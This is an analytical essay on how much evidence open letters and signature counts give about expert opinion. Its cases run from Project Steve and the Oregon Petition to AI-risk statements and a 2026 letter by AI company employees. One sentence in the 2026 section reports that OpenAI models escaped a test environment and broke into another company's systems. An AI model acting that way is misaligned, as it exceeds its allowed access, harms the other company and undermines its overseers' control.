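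The Steves signed a statement that evolution is well supported, that natural selection is one of its major mechanisms, and that creationism does not belong in public school science classes. According to the TalkOrigins Archive's *Project Steve*, 220 of them had signed when the project went public in February 2003. NCSE's *Project Steve* (2025) reports that the 1,500th signatory was an anthropologist at Vanderbilt University.

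NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions* uses census data to estimate how many scientists each Steve represents. About 1.6% of American men and 0.4% of American women have a qualifying name, an average of 1% of the population. Each Steve therefore represents about 100 scientists, and the first 220 represent 22,000. In April 2012 David Bailey, a mathematician, counted the names on both lists, and his totals can be compared by converting either one to the other's scale.

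| | Dissent list | Project Steve |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 840 | 1,202 |
| Steves only | about 8 | 1,202 |
| Scientists with any name | 840 | about 120,000 |

The ratio is about 143 to 1 on either common scale, though the raw totals, at about 1.4 to 1, make the dispute look fairly even. Leaving out signers from distant fields raises the ratio further. Bailey found that 708 of the Steves, but only 258 of the dissenters, had a doctorate or post in a field closely related to evolution, such as genetics or paleontology. Multiplying the 708 by 100 gives a ratio of about 274 to 1.

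The figure of 8 Steves assumes that the name is as common among dissenters as in the population. The TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CA111.1* counted the Steves when the dissent list had 400 names and found five, compared with more than 500 on the NCSE's list. On the first seven pages of the Discovery Institute's *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* (2023), six of roughly 290 names qualify, including one Étienne. That is about 2%, double the assumed rate, probably in part because most of the signers are men. At that rate, a list of 1,043 names would include about 22 Steves, and the 1,500 on the NCSE's list would outnumber them about 70 to 1.

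The same problem affects the NCSE's estimate of its own support. In a field where 90% of scientists are men, about 1.5% would be Steves, so each would represent only 68 colleagues. The 1,500 Steves would then represent about 101,000 scientists, compared with the NCSE's estimate of at least 150,000. Neither correction brings the two sides close to equal.

Counting only Steves works because parents choose a name long before the child has any opinion about evolution, so Steves should divide on the question much as other scientists of the same age, sex and country do. It also put the NCSE at a great disadvantage. The NCSE turned away about 99% of its potential supporters and still collected more names than the Discovery Institute, which could recruit any scientist in the world. A longer mailing list was enough to explain why BCS collected four times as many signatures as the Center for AI Safety.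 A similar explanation for a ratio of 70 or 140 to 1 would require the NCSE to have been that many times better at reaching supporters or persuading them to sign.

David Klinghoffer, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, accepted that the signers were a minority, but argued that questioning evolution can end a career, so each of them represents "some multiplier's worth of private skeptics", as The New American quotes him. The principle is sound, and people who worry about AI could have said the same before 2023. But to match 150,000 supporters of evolution, each of the 1,043 signers would have to represent about 144 scientists. The multiplier would have to be higher still because many supporters of evolution surely didn't sign either, since the NCSE circulated the first version of its statement quietly to a limited number of people.

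Project Steve still doesn't show what share of scientists accept evolution, because nobody counted the Steves who received the statement and declined to sign. If there were 2 million scientists, and so about 20,000 Steves, the 1,500 signers would show only that at least 7.5% of the Steves accept evolution. An anonymous survey could give a closer estimate and would also test Klinghoffer's claim about fear.

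The evolution texts, like the AI ones, aren't exact opposites. The TalkOrigins Archive points out that the dissent statement is not anti-evolution. A biologist who accepts that all living things share ancestors, but thinks other processes matter as much as natural selection, could sign both statements. The NCSE itself says the Steves know that "science is not conducted by voting".

Counting Steves on the AI lists would not help. The Center for AI Safety's list of October 2024 has nine among about 690 names, and multiplying by 100 gives 900, which is close to the number who had signed. The method is persuasive when one side leaves out nearly all its supporters by counting only Steves and still outnumbers everyone on the opposing list. That is possible only when opinion is extremely one-sided, and nothing suggests that opinion on extinction from AI is.

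### The Oregon Petition

Arthur Robinson, a biochemist who co-founded the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, is also on the dissent list. In 1998 he started a petition asking Americans with scientific training to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax* quotes the petition, in which signers urge the government to reject the treaty and anything like it. They say the limits would harm the environment, hold back science and damage people's health, and that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" that human emissions are causing, or will cause in the foreseeable future, "catastrophic heating" of the atmosphere.

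A scientist who accepted that emissions warm the planet could sign this if she expected the warming to be moderate or thought the evidence for a catastrophe was still weak. Others may have cared only about the treaty. But many people took the signatures as a denial of climate change itself. PolitiFact examined one such story in *No, 30,000 scientists have not said climate change* and found that its main flaw was misstating what the petition says. Robinson himself used the list more carefully. At a press briefing described in Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus*, he cited his 30,000 names as evidence that the United Nations' climate panel had not settled the question.

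Signers vouched for their own qualifications, according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against the climate consensus. A 2008 news story reposted by a marine biologist said that just over 9,000 of the 31,000 signers had doctorates (Fenner (2008), in *Petition saying the Global Warming theory is wrong has 31,000 signatures*). The organizers also sent out a manuscript that looked like an article from PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. PNAS disavowed any connection with it, according to Skeptical Science. Some recipients may have signed because they thought the academy endorsed the petition.

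A rule like this makes the eligible population very large. Skeptical Science contributor gpwayne estimates that 10 million people were eligible and that about 0.3% of them signed. Gigafact's figure is 0.25%.

Most of the 10 million probably never saw the petition, so the 0.3% is not the share of scientists who reject the consensus. The size of the population still matters, because a small minority of a huge group can fill a very long list. If only 1% of 10 million graduates agreed with Robinson, that would be 100,000 people, and he would need fewer than a third of them to sign.

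Most science graduates also know little about the climate. A dentist or an electrical engineer may have studied some relevant physics, but has no more reason than a lawyer to follow research on ocean temperatures. Learning what climate scientists think requires asking them, which several researchers have done.

For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a short online survey, and 3,146 replied. They asked whether human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing average global temperatures. Of all respondents, 82% said yes. Among those who specialized in climate science and published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) said yes. Other studies using different methods have found similar figures.

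The sample of 77 climate specialists is small, and about 70% of the people invited to the survey did not reply. But even if specialists who doubted a human influence had been only a third as likely to answer as the rest, they would make up only about 7% of climate specialists. Agreement was lower among respondents whose work was further from climate science, which also explains how Robinson could find so many signatories among people with science degrees. Skeptical Science also cites a 2021 review of 88,125 papers that put the consensus above 99%, but that figure counts papers rather than scientists, so it gives more weight to scientists who publish more.

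Doran and Zimmerman didn't ask Robinson's question, whether the warming would be catastrophic. A climate scientist could consistently answer yes in their survey and still doubt that it would be. Their results therefore refute the headlines about 31,000 scientists more directly than they refute the text those people signed.

### Economists on a carbon tax

A list of signatures sometimes gives an accurate impression of expert opinion. In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal published the "Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends". It called for a carbon tax that would rise each year and replace less efficient regulations, with the government returning all the revenue to Americans in equal payments. The first signers included 27 Nobel laureates and all four living former heads of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. More than 3,500 American economists eventually signed, about a ninth as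 many people as signed Robinson's petition.

A poll had already covered the statement's central claim. In December 2011 the University of Chicago's IGM Forum, which regularly polls a panel of about 40 prominent economists on policy, asked whether a tax on the carbon content of fuels would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than a collection of policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars. Around nine in ten agreed and almost nobody disagreed, though panelists could also answer "disagree" or "uncertain". The organizers had chosen the panel before asking this question, so economists who liked carbon taxes could not join in order to answer it.

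Both the poll and the list show support for the tax. The poll did not cover the equal payments, and an economist who favors a carbon tax might prefer to use the money to reduce income taxes. Some of the 3,500 may have signed despite the payments, as signers of the pause letter accepted parts of it that they disliked. The panel is also elite, and economists at smaller colleges or in business could hold different views. Even so, the answers of the 40 panelists are better evidence of the share of economists who favor the tax than the 3,500 signatures are, because the panelists could have answered no.

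### How many names a small minority can supply

One way to judge a long list of signatures is to work out how many a fringe could supply. The table assumes that 1% of the people eligible to sign hold the fringe view and that a third of them sign.

| Eligible people | Approximate number | Names from a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with a science degree | 10,000,000 | 33,000 |
| People who work in computing in Britain | at least 1,000,000 | 3,300 |
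| Members of BCS | 70,000 | 230 |
| Members of the American Economic Association | 20,000 | 67 |
| Authors in one year at six leading AI venues | 20,000 | 67 |

Robinson's petition has 31,487 names, about as many as a 1% minority would supply. The economists' statement has 3,500, some fifty times as many as a 1% minority of economists could supply, so the list could not have come from a fringe unless thousands of people signed something they did not believe. The comparison is rough because signers didn't have to belong to the American Economic Association, but even a large error in the group's size would not change the result.

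The BCS letter is harder to judge because anyone could sign it. Its 1,374 names are well above the 230 in the table, but that comparison works only if all the signers had to be BCS members. Far more people are in British computing than in BCS, so a small minority of them could have supplied every name. The extinction statement's 160 "AI Scientists" are more than twice the 67 in the last row, but a 1% minority would have supplied 200 names if all its members had signed. That statement's count alone can't rule out a very small minority, however eminent the signatories are.

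A loose credential rule therefore lets in people who know little about the subject, and it makes so many people eligible that almost any opinion can attract thousands of signatures. A strict rule would have made it impossible to collect 31,000 names from a fringe, although it still would not have shown what share of climate scientists agreed with Robinson.

None of these lists included a count of the people who read the text and declined to sign, not even the economists' list, which matched the poll. The lack of a count doesn't make a list misleading, but readers need other evidence to tell whether it is.

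BCS could presumably have gathered that evidence itself by emailing 1,000 of its roughly 70,000 members, chosen at random. It could have shown them the extinction statement and the sentence from its own letter, and asked whether they agreed with each. With 300 replies, the margin of error from chance would have been about 6 percentage points. Members who ignored the email might still have differed from those who answered, and many members don't work on AI. But the results would have included members who disagreed with BCS, and would have shown how many agreed with both statements.

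## The 2025 superintelligence statement and what more names add

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published a much shorter text, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction, and repeats the 2023 aim of creating common knowledge, this time about opposition to "a rush to superintelligence".

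Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* named an odd mixture of first signers: Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and the musician will.i.am.

The signatories did not all agree on what they had signed. In the launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Max Tegmark of the Institute said that "experts want to ban it". Russell, one of those experts, said in the same release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a blog post by two donors who had held off on earlier appeals,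 calls it a "pause". The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* again presented the demand as a forecast, although extinction is only one of the worries in the preamble.

### Experts within the total

The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 signers at the launch. The public could sign too, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported 32,214 soon afterward, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000. An undated copy of the statement's page lists 71,390. The highest published figure, and probably the latest, is 134,015, in the Future of Life Institute's listing of its open letters. An earlier copy of that listing has the same number, so it may also be out of date.

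None of these totals separates AI researchers from other signatories. Of the ten names at the top of the list, according to Mowshowitz, three are AI researchers (Bengio, Hinton and Russell). The list was chosen for breadth, and the other seven are two businessmen, two commentators, a former congressman, Rice, and Mullen of the Joint Chiefs. The release mentions five Nobel laureates, but only Hinton won his prize for work on AI. If 1,000 AI researchers have signed, which is a guess, they make up less than 1% of the 134,015 signatories, and the total could double without any more researchers signing.

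The names may also have been checked unevenly. At least 5,000 signatures came through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, had the impression that Ekō checked people less closely. Weaker checks would make a count of unknown engineers less reliable, but they matter little for Hinton or Rice, whose support is public.

### The company heads who declined

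Readers know how many people the organizers asked in one small group, the chief executives of the leading US developers. Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he offered the statement to all of them and none signed. He thinks the statement usefully separates people who want to build superintelligence safely from people who want nobody to race toward it, two groups that had both signed the 2023 sentence.

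Even with a known denominator, the lack of signatures doesn't show what the executives believe. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* points out that Musk and Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei has wished for more time. Tegmark told reporters he hadn't expected signatures, because the executives felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". Suppose four of five executives agree with the statement, and each of the four has a 5% chance of signing. The chance of no signatures is then 81%, compared with 100% if none of the five agreed, so an empty list barely helps distinguish the two cases.

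Employees had reasons to hesitate too. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that he would sign if he didn't fear the effect on his career. Tegmark invited people in that position to email him a promise to sign if some number of colleagues did the same. A commenter who apparently worked at OpenAI refused to sign but told colleagues it was safe to do so, since nobody there seemed to have suffered for supporting SB 1047. Another commenter didn't expect this assurance to bring in more signers, guessing that people worried about how conditions might change as well as about current ones.

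### The case for signing a text one roughly shares

*Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a LessWrong post aimed mainly at safety researchers, argues that researchers should sign if they agree with the statement's 30 words, whichever camp they belong to and even if they would have phrased it differently. Its author had circulated the statement secretly for months before the launch. Anyone worried about being misunderstood can add a public note of up to 600 characters. Signing also makes things easier for coworkers who have signed.

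Supporters of a similar one-sentence call for a ban had already responded to researchers who favored a ban but declined to sign, and had answers to most of their reasons. They argued that most people would be astonished by how many experts wanted a ban, and that politicians would not work this out from forum posts. Almost everyone would prefer different wording, so researchers who hold out for their own will never produce a joint statement.

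| Reason for declining | Supporters' answer |
|---|---|
| The sentence contains an ambiguous term | A short text can't hold everyone's nuances, and any change means asking every signer again |
| It leaves out my main concern | Adding that concern would put off people who have different ones |
| I comment on facts, not policy | Politicians need clear signals from experts, and silence has effects too |
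| I am not really an expert | The list can give each signer's role and let readers judge |
| We should save our influence for a crisis | People will handle a crisis badly if nobody has prepared them for it |

They accepted one good reason not to sign, which is that a researcher may agree with the core of a statement but find that it misstates her views. They still hoped she would weigh this against the value of being counted among the signatories.

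Some objections were specific to the October text. One commenter under Tegmark's post had signed the 2023 sentence and would have signed this one if it hadn't demanded public buy-in. The commenter listed things the public had once opposed that turned out well, including the smallpox vaccine, seatbelts and unleaded gasoline. The apparent OpenAI employee thought the text was too vague to turn into law and expected a prohibition to drive AI development into secrecy. According to Mowshowitz, the policy writer Dean Ball made the related complaint that nobody would enjoy signing a version that spelled out the enforcement. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for an end to child labor before anybody had defined "child" or "labor".

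Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". The "until" bothered him because he couldn't see how research would proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. Compromise wording evidently loses some people as well as gaining others, and an organizer can't always predict which.

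### What the recruitment argument does to the names

The advice to sign is honest because it doesn't ask anyone to endorse a sentence they reject, which Moshe Vardi did when he signed the pause letter. But it affects what a reader can later infer from the list about the signers' views.

The signers' notes show how widely their views can differ. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed but disputed both conditions. He wrote that "progress shouldn't be subjected to a public veto", and that scientific consensus alone would not be enough, just as a consensus of alchemists in 1100 could not have guaranteed a potion of immortality. Another signer, Tsvi, hesitated because the text seemed to permit superhuman AI once the conditions were met, which he thought would be too dangerous in many cases. He still "technically" agreed with the statement. The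 post also includes a sample note for people who believe that never building superintelligence "would be an immense tragedy" and only want to build it safely.

All of these people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. A signature is good evidence of that opinion, which is narrower than anything the 2023 sentence established, but weaker evidence of anything further. If people who want a permanent ban and people who want a ten-year delay both follow the advice and sign at the same rate, the likelihood ratio between those two opinions is 1, and a signature doesn't help tell them apart. The same is true of signers' estimates of the probability of extinction. One of the sample notes is for people who think the risk is small but worth acting on, and it gives a figure of 10–25%, which plenty of researchers would not call small.

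The 600-character notes are the best remedy in any of these statements, and the extinction statement would have been far more informative with them. Unfortunately, the notes are lost when someone quotes the total number of signatures.

### Whether the thousandth name adds evidence

Suppose the signatories did all express one belief, such as that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. In a 2001 paper, Goldman asks how a layperson who knows that one expert believes something should weigh a second expert's agreement. He answers that it counts only if, given that the first expert holds the belief, the second would be more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false. His extreme case is a guru whose slavish followers would believe him either way, so that even a thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's word.

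Goldman does not require complete independence. A researcher who learned of an argument from Hinton, checked it and would have rejected it if it had failed the check still adds some evidence. The table shows how quickly copying reduces the evidence a second expert adds. It assumes that a second expert who judges independently agrees with the first 60% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and that one who copies always agrees.

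| Chance that the second expert copies the first | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| 50% | 80% | 65% | 1.23 |
| 90% | 96% | 93% | 1.03 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

At 90%, about 22 such experts supply as much evidence as one who judges alone. Coady objected to Goldman that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow, and this objection has some force here. A machine-learning researcher who sides with Hinton over LeCun knows both men's work, and her choice is some evidence for an outsider even if she has never studied the question of extinction herself.

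Experts' opinions can depend on each other even without copying, because experts who have never met may rely on the same few papers and make the same mistake. Suppose that all experts accept a claim if it is true. If it is false, there is a 20% chance that one bad argument has persuaded the entire field, and otherwise each expert independently has an even chance of accepting it anyway. One expert's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, five experts' agreement 4.4, and ten experts' agreement just under 5. Even a thousand experts' agreement can't raise the ratio above 5, because it can't rule out the shared mistake. On these invented figures, names after the tenth add almost no evidence.

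A later name could still matter if the signer has different evidence. Mullen presumably knows more than Bengio about whether rival powers can keep an agreement, so his signature may add evidence on that point that another hundred computer scientists' signatures would not. Bannon's and Rice's signatures show that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, which is useful to know in Washington but is not evidence about whether anyone could control the technology.

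Most members of the public who sign such statements are already relying on the experts, and some petitions openly cite them. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a later pledge promoted by popular online video makers, calls for a global slowdown "alongside a chorus of experts". If ten million people sign it, politicians will learn something important about voters. But treating those signatures as further evidence that the danger is real, in addition to the experts' own, would count the experts' opinions twice.

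### Do large totals attract more names?

The statement's web page shows a running total of signatures at the top, and the LessWrong post urges researchers to sign before the count reaches milestones such as 100,000. Both would make sense if people are more willing to sign when many others already have.

Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, and colleagues tested this in a field experiment, described in *Social Information and Political Participation on the Internet* (2011). Participants could sign petitions and give money to causes. The researchers randomly varied whether participants learned how many others had taken part, and how large that number was. The effect of this information depended on the number and was strongest above a million, which none of the AI statements has come near.

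*How digital design shapes political participation* (2018), which Margetts also co-wrote, studied a change to the British government's petition website. When the site began showing trending petitions on its home page, the total number of signatures per day didn't rise, but the most popular petitions gained signatures at the expense of the less popular ones. Some visitors had apparently arrived without a cause in mind and signed what they saw others signing.

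These experiments studied ordinary members of the public and a range of causes, so they are weak evidence of how a professor of computer science behaves. They also measured signing, whereas Goldman's argument is about judgment, and a person's decision to sign can depend on other people even when his judgment doesn't. The employee who would sign if ten colleagues did has already made up his mind. If he joins them, his signature depends entirely on theirs, but his opinion doesn't, so it still counts in full. Baeza-Yates, who might not have signed the pause letter without its famous names, is harder to classify because he also rejected its argument. We can't tell from the total number of signatures whether it grew because frightened people felt safer or because indifferent people followed a crowd.

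### Numbers in place of reasons

Callard's complaint that the number of signers puts pressure on people to believe would apply even if every signer had judged independently, because names add no support to a text. The October statement, for example, contains no argument in its 30 words that superintelligence would be dangerous, and its preamble mentions worries without defending them.

Safety researchers can follow the technical debate, so the 134,015 signatures should not sway them. The best reply to Callard concerns people who can't follow it. A patient who can't read a scan asks who thinks it shows a tumor, what they know, whether they have anything to gain, and whether a second doctor looked at it separately. Ignoring the radiologist and studying the scan herself would not make her more rational. Goldman's paper is largely about how laypeople can work through such questions sensibly,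 and a list of names gives them somewhere to start.

But the reply is a much better defense of citing the names than of citing the number of signatures. A reader can look up what Hinton has worked on and what he gave up to speak, but can't examine a total that way. The reply also applies only to questions on which the signers are experts. Bengio's signature is evidence about whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, but he has no special authority on whether the public should have a veto. That is a question about democracy, and Soares and the commenter who listed vaccines and seatbelts disagreed with the statement's text on it.

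The same difficulty would arise in practice if governments adopted the prohibition, because they would one day have to decide whether the statement's first condition, "broad scientific consensus", had been met. A company that wanted the ban lifted could surely find a thousand scientists to sign a letter declaring superintelligence safe. The condition's drafters would presumably want to know how many scientists had been asked to sign.

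## The 2026 letter by employees of AI companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because each company has a limited number of employees, a reader can estimate what share of them signed. Such an estimate is harder for a list of "experts" or "notable figures", since nobody knows how many there are.

The letter is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. It warns of a "real risk" that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so the signers ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research.

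The signatories don't ask anyone to use those tools yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the letter doesn't tell any company to slow down now. An employee could want these tools while hoping that nobody ever needs them.

Some reports described the letter's request incorrectly. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) wrote for CNN that the signers had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) wrote that they had "begged" it to do so. The congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) described the request correctly in a statement on 4 August, but he cited the letter in support of "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the letter doesn't mention.

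### What share of each company signed

The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August, and in September Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 1,300. Most of the signers had therefore signed by the end of launch day.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved that evening on the code-sharing site GitHub, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. It is unclear how the organizers checked that people worked where they claimed. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said that he had signed under his real name and the organizers had preferred to show the pseudonym, so they evidently handled at least some entries by hand. Many of the prominent signatures are also easy to confirm. Anthropic announced that its chief executive,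 Dario Amodei, had signed, and several OpenAI researchers said on social media that they had too. Outsiders can't check the anonymous signatures in this way.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask looked up the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn on the day of the launch, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints his figures. The table combines these headcounts with the signatures on the GitHub copy. The last row instead uses a headcount of nearly 200,000 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

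| | Signers | Anonymous | Headcount | Share who signed | Share who signed by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 5,567 | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 10,473 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Google, compared with Google DeepMind's staff | 191 | 67 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Google, compared with all of Alphabet's staff | 191 | 67 | about 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% |

The 9.6% of Anthropic's staff who signed is a fairly good lower limit on support for the letter's request within the company, because the request is mild and few people are likely to have signed while rejecting it. The headcount is less certain, because LinkedIn includes former employees who haven't updated their profiles and omits employees who have no profile. The share would be 11.8% if Anthropic had 4,500 employees and 7.6% if it had 7,000. Excluding every anonymous signature would lower the 9.6% to about 7%. Even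 if all 190 people who signed between the launch and 2 August worked at Anthropic, the share would be only 13%.

The 3.2% figure for OpenAI is about as reliable. In February, Axios reported an estimate that the company had fewer than 10,000 employees, which is close to the LinkedIn figure for July.

The 1.9% for Google DeepMind is not a lower limit, because the list gives most of these signers' employer only as Google, and they include a security officer at Google Cloud who works with media companies. If only 100 of the 191 worked at DeepMind, its share would be 1%. The 0.1% for Alphabet is a valid lower limit, but it is almost useless because most of Alphabet's employees have nothing to do with advanced AI. The same problem affects Meta, which had 62 signers and has tens of thousands of employees.

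The share of research staff who signed would be more informative, but there appear to be no published counts of researchers at these companies. Job titles on the list often don't show who is a researcher, because Anthropic and OpenAI call many engineers and researchers alike "Member of Technical Staff", and many signers gave no title. The signers also include recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer, and the headcounts include such staff too. If researchers were more likely to sign than other employees, more than 9.6% of Anthropic's researchers signed.

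Senior staff were probably overrepresented. The signers included five of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta AI's chief scientist. Trask put the share of employees who signed at 4% across the three companies. Mowshowitz thought the share was far higher among the biggest names, and that the organizers had concentrated on people near the top. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the letter showed a "strong consensus" in the industry. There may be a consensus, but signatures from 4% of employees can't establish it.

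### Companies with few signers

Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. Anthropic's employees may be more worried, since the company has always presented itself as concerned with safety and probably attracts people who share that concern. But the organizers may also have had better contacts there. Suppose 60% of the staff at both companies supported the request, and 40% of supporters signed if shown the letter. The organizers would then have produced the shares in the table by reaching 40% of Anthropic's employees and 13% of OpenAI's. We can't tell from the headcounts how many people at each company received the letter.

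The balance of signers between companies can change greatly from one letter to the next. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to stand together against the Pentagon's demands over military uses of AI. At an early count, Axios reported more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, about four to one. The July letter had 330 signers from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The balance changed because the July letter had a different subject and different people circulated it, not because Google's employees had become more timid.

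Only 18 signers on the launch-day copy worked outside the four companies with the most names. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was "conspicuously missing". Its engineers may be unconcerned, or nobody there may have known the organizers. The engineers may also have worried about how Musk would react, although, according to Gold, he had recently endorsed Hassabis's proposed standards body.

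### Signing while employed

Employees who sign by name let colleagues, managers and future employers know that they think their industry might have to slow down. At least one employee of an AI company didn't sign the superintelligence statement in October 2025 because he feared for his career. The risk was much smaller in July 2026, because many of the people who might have punished signers had also signed.

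Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter on the day it came out, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to help build the tools. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google had not responded when she published her article.

The public endorsements came too late to influence most signers. More than 1,000 people had already signed, and the roughly 190 who joined over the next five days make up only 14% of the later total. But employees may have known their companies' views well before the launch. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters the following day that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. An OpenAI employee who already knew this would have had little reason to fear signing,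 and might even have wondered how not signing would look.

Some evidence suggests that such pressure was weak. At Anthropic, nine in ten employees did not sign, although the chief executive and four other co-founders had. By contrast, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter in November 2023 demanding that the board bring Altman back after firing him. Employees of an AI company can sign almost unanimously when the matter affects them directly and they can see everyone around them signing. The July 2026 letter drew no such near-unanimous support, though a vice president who reported to a signer may have felt more pressure than a junior engineer.

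The 128 anonymous signatures from Anthropic are harder to verify than the named ones, but less likely to be the result of conformity, because someone who signed only to please a manager would have used their name to get credit for it. The anonymous signatures also suggest that some employees saw a risk in being identified, even though the company's chief executive had signed. These employees may have been worried about online abuse or a future employer with different views. Foreign employees may not have wanted to be on record petitioning the US government.

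Neither Google nor Meta had endorsed the letter. At Google, 35% of signers stayed anonymous, compared with 24% at Anthropic, 18% at OpenAI and 18% (11 of 62) at Meta. Google's higher rate would make sense if an endorsement made people feel safer signing by name. Meta's rate doesn't fit that explanation, but perhaps the Meta employees who were most nervous about signing didn't sign even anonymously.

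### The "right to warn" letter

Signing was probably much riskier in June 2024, when current and former employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven signers from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen were anonymous, according to The Hill.

They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They asked companies to give up agreements that banned criticism over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* adds that they wanted protection from retaliation.

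The 2024 signers were accusing their current or former employers, and no company had helped with the wording. Nearly half withheld their names, about twice the proportion in 2026. A 2024 signature is therefore better evidence of strong feeling than a typical 2026 signature, because people with only a mild concern would have been unlikely to take the risk.

On its first day, the 2026 list was 87 times as long as the 2024 list. Some of the difference must reflect a real change in opinion, because AI systems had become far more capable. A week before the launch, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and at least one signer mentioned the incident in his comment. But the companies had also grown, the request was milder, and signing no longer meant defying company leadership. If confidentiality agreements were as restrictive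 as the 2024 letter claimed, few employees would have signed it even if many agreed with it.

### What the signers wrote

Signers could add a personal comment, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day. These comments are the best evidence of how signers read the letter. About half a dozen commenters call for slowing down soon, and about fifteen mainly want the option to slow down. Most of the other comments are about risk, competition or regulation in general.

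Leo Gao of OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AI reaches a critical point, and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague David Clyde was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that people in China and the US would see that "all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down", though most of the other signers had not signed on to that view.

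Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace of development was "yet dangerous", but wanted a way to slow down in case it became dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, and thought people should design it carefully before a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned attempt to slow down could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred methodical research to a panicked reaction.

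Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan he had talked to many signers and "they don't want a pause". He was probably right about most of the people he had met, but Gao and Clyde do want a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quoted other signers' reservations under a heading about the signatories' disagreements. They disagree about when to slow down and who should be in charge. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any government tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

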